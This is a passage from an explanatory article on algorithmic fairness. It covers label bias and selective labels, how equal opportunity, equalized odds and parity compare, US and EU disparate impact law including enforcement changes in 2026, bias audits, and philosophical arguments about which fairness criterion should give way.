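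Suppose the best classifier selects 2,000 of the 4,000 people in each group and is wrong about 20% of them. In each group, 1,600 of the people it selects are qualified. If the records mislabel a random half of group B's qualified people as unqualified, they show only 800 qualified and 1,200 unqualified people among the 2,000 selected from B. Ordinary training would then produce a model that rejects everyone in group B, because rejecting those 2,000 people instead of selecting them reduces the recorded errors among them from 1,200 to 800.

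Under an equal opportunity constraint, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A. Rejecting everyone would remove 400 errors in B but add 1,200 in A, so training keeps the best classifier. The constraint permits that classifier because its recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

Let r be group B's share of the population, v the share of its qualified people whom the records mislabel, and e the classifier's error rate. With mislabeling alone, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

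2 × r × v × (1 − e) < 1 − 2e

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.6. A large group A helps because rejecting everyone then causes more errors. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the error rate is below a third, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier however severe the random bias is, even if some people are also missing from the data. Sharma and Deshpande prove that recovery fails whenever the full version of the condition is not met.

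#### Other constraints

Equalized odds cannot correct mislabeling. In the example, the best classifier has a false positive rate of 20% in group A but a recorded rate of 40% in group B, so the constraint rules it out.

Parity is adequate if mislabeling is the only problem, although Blum and Stangl say that it is inadequate too. The best classifier selects half of each group whatever the labels are, so it meets parity. Under parity, rejecting everyone in B would again require rejecting everyone in A. In this case, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for parity reduces to the same inequality as the one for equal opportunity.

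People missing from the training data are a bigger problem for parity than for equal opportunity. Suppose groups A and B each have 4,000 people, half of them qualified, but 1,000 of B's qualified people are missing from the data. A perfect classifier then selects 50% of A and only 33% of B in the data, so training with a parity constraint would rule it out. It still meets equal opportunity, because it selects every qualified person in the data.

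Sharma and Deshpande's condition suggests that parity could recover the classifier even here. Their derivation differs in that it averages over each group's original members, including those who later drop out of the data. A lender could similarly measure selection rates among all its applicants, which does not require knowing their outcomes.

Another approach is to give group B's recorded positives more weight until positives make up the same share of group B as of group A. The next table compares the options when the conditions on group size and error rate hold.

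| Problem in group B's data | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Parity on the training data | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people missing at random | Recovers | Recovers | Fails | Recovers |
| Qualified people mislabeled at random | Recovers | Fails | Recovers | Recovers |
| Both, with unqualified people possibly missing too | Recovers | Fails | Fails in general | Can fail |

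Reweighting can fail in the last row because the biases can cancel out in the share of people recorded as qualified. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 people in group B are qualified, but the records label half of them unqualified and omit two-thirds of the people who really are unqualified. The data then show 500 qualified people out of 2,000, which is 25%, the same as the true share, so reweighting changes nothing.

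Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also use reweighting. They assume that unbiased labels were overwritten by someone who meant to label people accurately but may have been biased against certain groups. In the 2020 version of their paper, Blum and Stangl add that a calibration constraint can make the effect of missing people worse than it would be with no constraint.

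#### Why recovery may be only partial

Blum and Stangl's result depends on people being sharply divided in how likely they are to be qualified. In the example above, everyone has either an 80% or a 20% chance. Sharma and Deshpande show that the biased records and the constraint together shift each group's threshold. If both thresholds stay between 20% and 80%, no decision changes.

The lender's scores have no such divide, so shifting the thresholds does change its decisions. Suppose again that half of B's qualified people are mislabeled and that both groups have the ROC curve from the earlier example. The table shows the rules the lender would choose by maximizing accuracy on the records, and how they perform on the true outcomes.

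| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,500 | 0 | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Equal opportunity or parity | 625 | 625 | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Best rule for the true outcomes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Without a constraint, the lender rejects everyone in B, because even a person who is certain to repay has only a 50% chance of being recorded as having repaid. Either constraint improves true accuracy, but closes only about half the gap to the best rule. The three rules rank in the opposite order on recorded accuracy, so a lender that judged the constraints by its own records would wrongly conclude that they reduce accuracy.

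Sharma and Deshpande extend the recovery result to error rates that vary from person to person but stay below a limit. For arbitrary data, they let the classifier decline to decide about people whose chances are too close to even. If the best classifier of this kind meets equal opportunity among the people it decides about, training on biased records can recover its decisions for them. They also cover restricted types of model, if the best model of that type remains the best after small changes to people's probabilities.

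Repeated bias is harder to correct. If a second round of mislabeling hid half of the remaining qualified people in the 20%-error example, rejecting everyone would produce 1,200 fewer recorded errors in B than the best classifier and 1,200 more in A. The two would tie on total recorded errors, so training could select either one.

All of these results assume unlimited data and mislabeling that is random among qualified people in group B. The main ones also assume equal true base rates. Blum and Stangl defend that assumption for some settings, such as crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group much more often.

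### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects employers, who never see the work of people they turn down. It makes the true positive rate impossible to calculate directly, because its denominator includes qualified people who were rejected.

Suppose the lender approves 1,500 of 4,000 applicants in group B, and 1,000 of them repay. It knows its selection rate, 37.5%, and its positive predictive value, 66.7%. Its true positive rate is 1,000 divided by the number of all applicants who would have repaid, including those it rejected. Anywhere from none to all of the 2,500 rejected applicants might have repaid, so the rate could be anything from 29% to 100%. If the lender calculated the rate from its own borrowers alone, it would get 100%, because it approved all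 of them.

Base rates calculated from past loans can be just as misleading. Under the most accurate rule in the earlier example, the lender approved 1,500 people from group A and 250 from group B, and two-thirds of the borrowers from each group repaid. Base rates calculated from these loans would be equal, although the true rates were 50% for group A and 25% for group B.

There are several ways to estimate the missing outcomes, each with its own assumptions.

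| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Approve a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be rejected | Accepting extra defaults, and a large enough sample in each group |
| Estimate outcomes from approved applicants with similar features | Some approvals among every kind of applicant, and no unrecorded information that affects both approval and repayment |
| Compare strict and lenient loan officers | Officers who receive similar applicants |
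| Fill in outcomes where experts consistently agree | Experts who are right when they agree |
| Assume that the groups have equal base rates | Groups that are in fact equally qualified |

A random sample needs the fewest assumptions. If the lender approved 100 of the 2,500 rejected applicants at random and 40 repaid, it would estimate that 1,000 of the 2,500 are qualified, which gives a true positive rate of 50%. Sampling error would leave a range of about 45% to 57% for that rate, and 60 of the test loans would default.

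Estimating from similar approved applicants avoids those losses, but a lender with a strict cutoff has no approved applicants below it to compare. If loan officers approve some low scorers after an interview, those borrowers are probably better risks than the low scorers they reject. A lender using them for comparison might estimate that 50% of rejected applicants would repay when only 40% would, and so calculate a true positive rate of 44% when the actual rate is 50%.

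Blum and Stangl mention an approach by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova that adds examples to the training data to improve predictions under selective labels. The approach relies on consistency among experts, so it could reproduce a bias that the experts share.

A lender that assumes equal base rates can compare true positive rates without estimating missing outcomes. Under that assumption, the rates are equal exactly when the same share of each group is both approved and repays. In the loan book above, 25% of A and about 4% of B were approved and repaid, so the lender would conclude that qualified people in A were six times as likely to be approved as those in B. With the true base rates of 50% and 25%, they were only three times as likely.

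### What fairness statistics cannot reveal

Hardt and colleagues prove a general limit on the statistics an auditor might use to check whether the records are biased. They call a measure oblivious if it uses only people's groups, their recorded outcomes, and the decisions or scores they receive. Parity, equal opportunity and the other criteria compared here are all oblivious. Hardt and colleagues show that different causal structures, which may call for different judgments about fairness, can produce the same joint distribution of these variables, and when they do, no oblivious test can tell them apart.

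The lender's decisions in group B illustrate the problem:

| Recorded outcome in group B | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Unqualified | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If the records are accurate, the lender has used a partial lottery that weakens its predictions for group B. If the records mislabel half of B's qualified people, the lender has used an ordinary threshold and treated both groups identically. Both cases produce the same counts, so every statistic calculated from them is the same.

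Hardt and colleagues avoid going further because that would require subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features. An investigator who can verify the records could instead check 300 randomly chosen people in group B whom the records list as unqualified. A reliable check would find that about 100 of them were qualified if the mislabeling had occurred, and none if the records were accurate.

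## What anti-discrimination law and audits measure

In the United States, a gap in selection rates can start a disparate impact case, but the employer can defend the practice that caused the gap, usually by showing that it predicts who will do the job well. Both selection rates and error rates can therefore matter in a case, whereas many official audits measure only selection rates.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

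The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

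*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the steps for a case that reaches summary judgment or trial.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The person suing | A particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin |
| Justification | The employer | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
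| Alternative | The person suing | The employer refuses to adopt another practice that would reduce the disparity |

At the first step, the plaintiff must show what caused the gap as well as the gap itself. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaska salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court ruled that these figures were not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. Someone who challenges a hiring model would have to show that the model caused the gap, rather than the employer's advertising or interviews.

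### The four-fifths rule as a screening test

The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step, and regulators designed it only to help them choose which cases to examine. Watkins and colleagues trace it to California guidance from 1972. By one account, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, and the rule spared enforcement staff from running statistical tests. Federal agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies said then that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition."

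Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and the two can give different results. If an employer hires 50% of 10,000 applicants from group A and 47% of 10,000 from group B, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.94. This is well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. Conversely, the ratio often falls below 0.8 by chance when an employer hires few people. Watkins and colleagues cite a federal case in which passing the four-fifths rule did not protect the defendant, because other tests showed a significant disparity.

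The result also depends on whom the court compares. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court said the proper comparison is usually with qualified people in the labor market. If "qualified" meant everyone who would do the job well, the ratio of selection rates among qualified people would be a ratio of true positive rates, and the first step would test equal opportunity. But courts have to use qualifications they can observe, such as a license or a degree, so the comparison falls between the two criteria.

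### How software toolkits use the rule

Watkins and colleagues argue that fairness software treats this screening rule as the whole doctrine. Six of the seven toolkits and commercial products they reviewed suggested a threshold of 80%. The open-source toolkits together had more than 600,000 downloads by February 2022.

The documentation for the Audit-AI toolkit describes a ratio above 0.8 as the legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. A commercial product applies similar thresholds to mortgages, although the federal fair lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule. Microsoft's Fairlearn has no recommended threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found that one data scientist looked for one there and then took the 80% figure from a different toolkit.

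Another toolkit, Aequitas, also applies the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to error rates, which has no basis in the guidelines. This test can give contradictory results for equal opportunity. If a model selects 90% of qualified people in one group and 73% in the other, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.81, which passes, but the false negative rates are 10% and 27%, a ratio of 2.7, which is far above the limit of 1.25.

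The metric that Feldman and colleagues introduced also differs from the guidelines in that it divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's, while the guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate. If an employer hired 30% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the metric would be 1.67 and would not indicate disparate impact against the minority, but the guidelines' ratio for the majority would be 0.6.

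Watkins and colleagues want researchers to stop calling the metric "disparate impact." They object to the name and the legal claims people attach to it. A developer can still use the ratio to find a gap worth investigating.

### Where error rates enter the analysis

Under the Uniform Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validation often means showing that people with higher scores do the job better, which requires data on outcomes. A model that selects good and poor workers at the same rate would fail this kind of validation, whatever its selection ratio. A test may also be unfair under the guidelines if one group scores lower and the difference does not appear in measures of job performance.

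The doctrine therefore does not simply require parity at the expense of equal opportunity. A perfect predictor can have a low ratio, such as the hypothetical bank's 0.30, which is strong evidence of a disparity. But the employer could defend the predictor at the second step, and any alternative with a smaller gap would have to make some wrong predictions.

A classifier that meets parity can escape scrutiny even if its error rates are very unequal. At operating point D, for example, the bank approves a much larger share of repayers in group B than in group A, but a court that compared approval rates among all applicants would find no disparity for the bank to justify.

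*Consider the Alternatives* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) applies the three steps directly to error rates. The first step is to measure the difference in true positive rates, the second is to consider whether accuracy justifies it, and the third is to look for a fairer classifier. The paper gives two examples in which a classifier is always right about one group and wrong about half of the other. In one, another classifier has equal error rates for both groups and better accuracy, so using the original is unjustified. In the other, the only obvious way to equalize the error rates would make the predictions far worse. The gap in error rates alone cannot distinguish these cases.

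Rothblum and Yona's method rules out a classifier if an alternative narrows the gap without losing too much accuracy. A parameter, γ, sets how many units of fairness one unit of accuracy is worth. In the lender example, lowering accuracy from 69.8% to 69.0% shrinks the gap in true positive rates from 33.3 points to 10.4. Without the scaling they apply to accuracy, the method would allow the more accurate rule only if γ were at least 29.

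The law sets no such exchange rate. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an alternative must be equally effective, taking its costs into account, although the statute does not contain the words "equally effective". On that reading, even the small loss of accuracy in this example could rule out the alternative.

### Limits on using group-specific thresholds

The fairer rule in that example has another legal problem because it sets a separate cutoff for each group. Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The 1991 amendments specifically forbid employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs based on these characteristics. Lawyers may disagree about whether a particular model counts as an employment test, but separate cutoffs carry a clear legal risk.

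Discarding a test because of its results can also be illegal. New Haven threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

Whether equal opportunity requires separate thresholds depends on the score. Suppose an employer has the same numbers as the lender with 4,000 applicants in each group. It uses a test on which good workers have the same distribution of marks in both groups, and poor workers do too. A single pass mark can then produce the same results as the lender's equal opportunity rule, including its ratio of 0.83, without taking group membership into account.

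The lender's most accurate rule would be harder to defend in hiring. It would require every applicant to have the same minimum 50% chance of being a good worker, but because good workers are rarer in B, the pass mark for that group would have to be higher.

Exact parity would require a lower pass mark for B. If good workers in B had lower marks than good workers in A, equal opportunity would normally require separate pass marks too. The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied had this problem.

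### Hiding the group from the model

Some methods use people's groups during training but not when making decisions. Developers hope to reduce disparities this way without treating anyone differently by group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that a model trained this way may use other features as stand-ins for the group.

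In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring but tended to be longer for women. An ordinary model was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A method designed to equalize hiring rates without seeing applicants' sex hired women at 105% of the rate for men, but was only 74% accurate.

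The method reached near-parity by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the employer would have hired before, and it accepted some long-haired men with less experience. Employers are unlikely to collect data on hair length, but many ordinary features also correlate with group membership.

Lipton and colleagues prove that for any pair of selection rates, using a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as a method that doesn't use group membership when making decisions. Separate thresholds change the decisions that reduce accuracy the least, by accepting the most promising people who would otherwise be rejected in one group or rejecting the least promising people who would otherwise be accepted in the other. They also preserve the ranking within each group.

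The researchers tested this on about 9,000 applications to a master's program, after relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate bias. The method without access to gender raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. Five of the 43 students newly rejected by the method without access to gender were women.

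These results concern parity, and Lipton and colleagues note that they do not directly apply to equal opportunity. The results also do not settle the legal question. Choosing a test in advance with its effects in mind may be safer than changing its results afterward, and Lipton and colleagues consider hidden-group methods consistent with *Ricci* in this respect. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

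### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases.

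On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for disparate effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that disparate impact doctrine is valid only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job related. Employers would have much less need for evidence about a model's error rates.

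Several agencies have changed their rules or policies:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal funds.
- In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory because of unintentional effects, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes.
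- In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule removing references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations.

The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. In October, it sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency is also trying to end large employers' annual reports on their workforce demographics (ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026)).

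But an executive order or a legal opinion cannot repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the three steps, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as an employment lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The Supreme Court has also recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Justice Department's arguments in their defense, so courts may eventually narrow the doctrine.

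Employers can also be liable under state law. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some states may still require employers to collect demographic data.

### What different audits measure

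New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require auditors to calculate error rates.

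The median score can be far from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 55% of A and 45% of B score above the median. The audit would report only the ratio of these two rates, 0.82. But if the employer interviews the top 5% of applicants, who include 7% of A and 3% of B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for profiling systems that pick people for closer investigation. According to Bargh and colleagues, it requires investigators to compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. They prove that these shares match if and only if selection rates are equal across groups, so the comparison is another way to measure parity. For example, young workers are 25% of the hypothetical bank's applicants. They are 21% of the people selected at operating point B, where parity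 fails, and 25% at point C, where it holds.

The framework does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates. Investigators often cannot calculate them, because an agency may learn the truth only about the people it investigates. An audit of checks on Dutch student grants faced this kind of problem and compared groups' representation instead. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors at least estimate whether base rates differ before they interpret such results.

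EU law is broader than US law. Under the Race Equality Directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Courts can consider statistics, but the directive sets no threshold ratio for disadvantage. As in the United States, error rates can help show whether a practice is justified. Showing that a practice is "necessary" is harder than showing the rational purpose that the US Office of Legal Counsel would accept.

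*Seymour-Smith*, a sex discrimination case from 1999, shows how much discretion courts have. A British rule let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, which 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had completed in 1985. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.89, and the European Court of Justice doubted that the difference was large enough to suggest discrimination. Comparing the shares excluded instead, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, gives a ratio of 0.73. Britain's House of Lords later found that the persistent gap was considerable, but that the government had justified the rule.

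ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, which public courts used, published enough data to compare these approaches. The table covers only Black and white defendants.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| Share of high-risk labels | 71.8% | 28.2% |
| Labeled low-risk | 41.2% | 65.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

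An auditor using the Dutch measure would find that Black defendants received a disproportionate share of high-risk labels. One using New York's measure, with a low-risk label as the favorable outcome, would calculate a ratio of 0.63. Either auditor would have to check who reoffended, as ProPublica did, to learn that unequal error rates rather than base rates caused most of the disparity.

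## Arguments over which criterion should give way

The theorems show which criteria cannot hold together, but not which of them a lender should give up. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, surveys the responses and finds no consensus. Some researchers keep calibration and accept unequal error rates, while others try to narrow the differences in outcomes. Still others would ask the people affected, or change the setting in which the decision arises. Much of this debate is about calibration and error rates, so researchers often leave open what their views imply for parity.

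### The lender's options

Suppose the lender with 4,000 applicants in each group keeps its rule for group A, which is to approve everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It then approves 1,500 people in that group, including half of the 2,000 who would repay. The lender has four options for group B, where 1,000 people would repay.

| Rule for group B | Cutoff | Approved | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Cost of refusing a repayer, if approving a defaulter costs 1 |
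|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff as group A | 50% | 250 | 833 | 83 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | 25% | 1,250 | 500 | 750 | 3 |
| Parity | 23% | 1,500 | 440 | 940 | 3.4 |
| Both criteria | Partial lottery | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | No value fits |

The last column shows how bad refusing a repayer must be, relative to approving a defaulter, to justify each cutoff. Among people with a 25% chance of repaying, the lender approves three defaulters for every repayer. Approving them makes sense only if refusing a repayer is at least three times as bad as approving a defaulter.

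The parity rule makes fewer mistakes of each kind than the rule that meets both criteria, so it is the better choice however a lender weighs the two kinds. A lender that still insists on both criteria must value equal true positive rates for their own sake, even though they help nobody in this case. That is a good reason to let one criterion give way.

### Putting equal opportunity first

Equal opportunity allows a perfect predictor and protects people who would repay a loan. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) links equal opportunity to rewarding merit and effort, whereas parity can give groups with different levels of merit the same expected outcome.

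Another argument draws on what the philosopher Grant calls evidentiary unfairness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a wealthy area, so those who would repay struggle to show that they differ from their neighbors. With a single cutoff, the lender refuses five out of six repayers in group B. Equal opportunity reduces that share to half, the same as in group A.

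McNamara (2019) proves in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* that if an informative but imperfect classifier meets equalized odds, its selection gap is smaller than the gap in base rates. The lender's equal opportunity rule also meets equalized odds, so it has this advantage, which would shrink as predictions improved.

The main reply is that equal opportunity takes the recorded outcomes and the existing base rates as given. The records may be wrong, but this is a problem even if they are right. Suppose half of group B would have repaid if employers had not discriminated against them. Then discrimination has made 1,000 people who would have been good borrowers count as unqualified, and equal opportunity gives them no claim to a loan.

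A lender that accepts the case for equal opportunity would prioritize it and relax parity. It would approve 1,250 people from group B, which gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.83. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, so allowing a modest gap in approval rates removes the conflict in this case.

### Putting parity first

People who think injustice caused the difference in base rates have a reason to correct for it in the decision itself. Raghavan describes a proposal by Davis and colleagues for "algorithmic reparation," under which a hiring algorithm in the technology industry would give higher scores to women, trans and non-binary applicants. The reasoning behind this proposal also supports giving group B more loans than its current repayment rate would justify, although Davis and colleagues do not defend parity as a metric and consider debates over metrics beside the point.

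Another argument is that everyone should share some benefits and burdens regardless of any predictions about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Schauer's example of airport screening, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers pose more risk. Many people see that as fair because it ignores the differences. Eva, by contrast, has the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier, and proposes that each group's average score should follow its base rate. Schauer's argument seems stronger for a basic bank account than for a large loan, which can hurt a borrower who fails to repay it.

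Critics reply that a decision maker can meet parity by choosing carelessly in one group. Hardt and colleagues raised this objection, and *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) repeats it. It is a good objection to parity as the only requirement, but a weaker one against a lender that puts parity first and accuracy second, since that lender would approve the 1,500 highest-scoring people in group B.

The harder problem is that the lender approves 250 more people in group B under parity than under equal opportunity, and 190 of them will default. Under parity, all 250 approvals count as benefits. But if a default ruins a borrower's credit record, many of the 190 may be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

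If a lender puts parity first, it would have to relax equal opportunity, and 56% of repayers in group B would get loans, compared with 50% in group A. People who see parity as compensation for past injustice may accept that difference, but people who think loans should go to individuals on merit will not, because repayers in group A did nothing to deserve a lower chance.

### Hedden's coin example

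Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that neither criterion is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. He lists eleven statistical criteria and looks for a clearly fair algorithm that violates them, because any criterion that a fair algorithm violates cannot be necessary for fairness.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random, labeled with its probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm uses the labeled probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

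Suppose each room has 20 people and the coins land as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
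| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Although the base rates are equal, the algorithm satisfies only calibration out of the eleven criteria. It fails parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. This happens because most people in room A are easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin that is close to even. The 10-point selection gap comes entirely from error rates, as true positives add 15 points and false positives subtract 5.

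Hedden anticipates the objection that these predictions have no consequences. He replies that we could add payoffs for each prediction, and the algorithm would still treat nobody differently because of their room. The argument also doesn't depend on coins. If borrowers were randomly assigned to the two rooms, a calibrated algorithm that predicted default could violate the same ten criteria. The argument would hold even if past injustice had shaped the borrowers' features, since the algorithm would still not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

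On this view, the lender should keep its scores calibrated and stop judging them by parity or equal opportunity. It would not have to use a 50% cutoff for everyone. Hedden separates predictions from decisions, and he lists different cutoffs for different groups as one possible remedy for unjust effects, along with changes to taxes or other policies. The lender could therefore still approve 1,250 people from group B, but it would do so because of the loans' effects, not because the scores were defective.

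### Objections to Hedden's argument

*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not always necessary. It argues that his example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, for which some of the criteria might be necessary. This is compatible with Hedden's conclusion, because one counterexample refutes only the claim that a criterion is always necessary.

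Other critics object to the use of invented groups. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being in that room does not affect their coins. Lazar and Stone argue that background injustice can make differences in accuracy morally important. For them, a model is unfair if it predicts less well for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve those predictions without unreasonably harming predictions for others. The lender's score separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, so it would probably pass this test. If it separated them less well in group B, the lender would have to try to improve it.

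Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2025) replies that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every possible group. Suppose 60% of people with a score of 0.6 repay in both group A and group B, but the rate is 80% among those with savings and 40% among those without. The score is calibrated for A and B, but it is too low for people with savings and too high for people without. Calibration therefore gives scores the same meaning only across the groups someone has chosen to compare.

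Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden describes two rooms of unlabeled coins, where each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Calibrating the scores requires using the room each coin is in, and Hedden would rather do that than give up calibration.

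*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) agrees with Hedden that statistical criteria are inadequate, but looks for what they miss in the evidence behind a prediction. It proposes a counterfactual test of whether that evidence would still be good if there had been no injustice. A lender could apply the test to each feature in its score. A neighborhood might predict default only because banks once refused to lend there, whereas a borrower's current debts would probably be informative in any case. The lender would then remove neighborhood from the score and keep current debts, whatever the effect on parity or equal opportunity. The test is difficult to apply because nobody can observe the world without the injustice.

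### Treating error rates as evidence

Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about people, while fairness concerns how to treat them. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can show how a decision maker weighs the two errors against each other. Babic and Johnson King (2025) use the same ratio to check whether a decision maker cares equally about each group.

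With a 50% cutoff for everyone, the lender approves one defaulter for every two repayers it refuses in group A, and one for every ten in group B. Because the cutoff is the same, the lender weighs the two errors the same way in both groups. The ratios differ because a smaller share of people in B would repay, not because the lender cares less about refusing good borrowers there. Hellman knows that base rates affect the ratio, so she treats a difference as a sign of possible unfairness and not as proof.

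Long denies that fairness requires equal error rates, but argues that a decision maker should give equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group. If a mistake does more harm in one group, the cutoffs should differ. For example, people in group B may have no other lender, so that refusing a repayer in that group is three times as bad as approving a defaulter. The right cutoff for group B is then 25%, the same as under equal opportunity. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, also look to consequences. According to Raghavan, their answer depends on whether one group ends up worse off than the other.

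A lender that followed Long would stop treating either criterion as a rule and calculate each cutoff from the harm that mistakes cause. This approach explains why unequal error rates sometimes matter and sometimes don't. But the cutoffs depend heavily on estimates of harm that are hard to check. If refusing a repayer in B were only twice as bad as approving a defaulter, the cutoff would be 33% and the lender would approve 667 people instead of 1,250.

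### Changing the decision and its stakes

Green (*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, 2021) objects to treating the choice of a metric as the main problem. He argues that the theorems seem to make fairness impossible because researchers look only at isolated decisions. He would first identify the inequality behind a decision, then look for reforms that could reduce it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help.

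Mayson makes a similar argument about criminal justice, where she would treat a high-risk score as a sign that someone needs support. Wrongly labeling more Black defendants high-risk is unfair to them if it leads to jail, but may not be if it leads to a helpful service.

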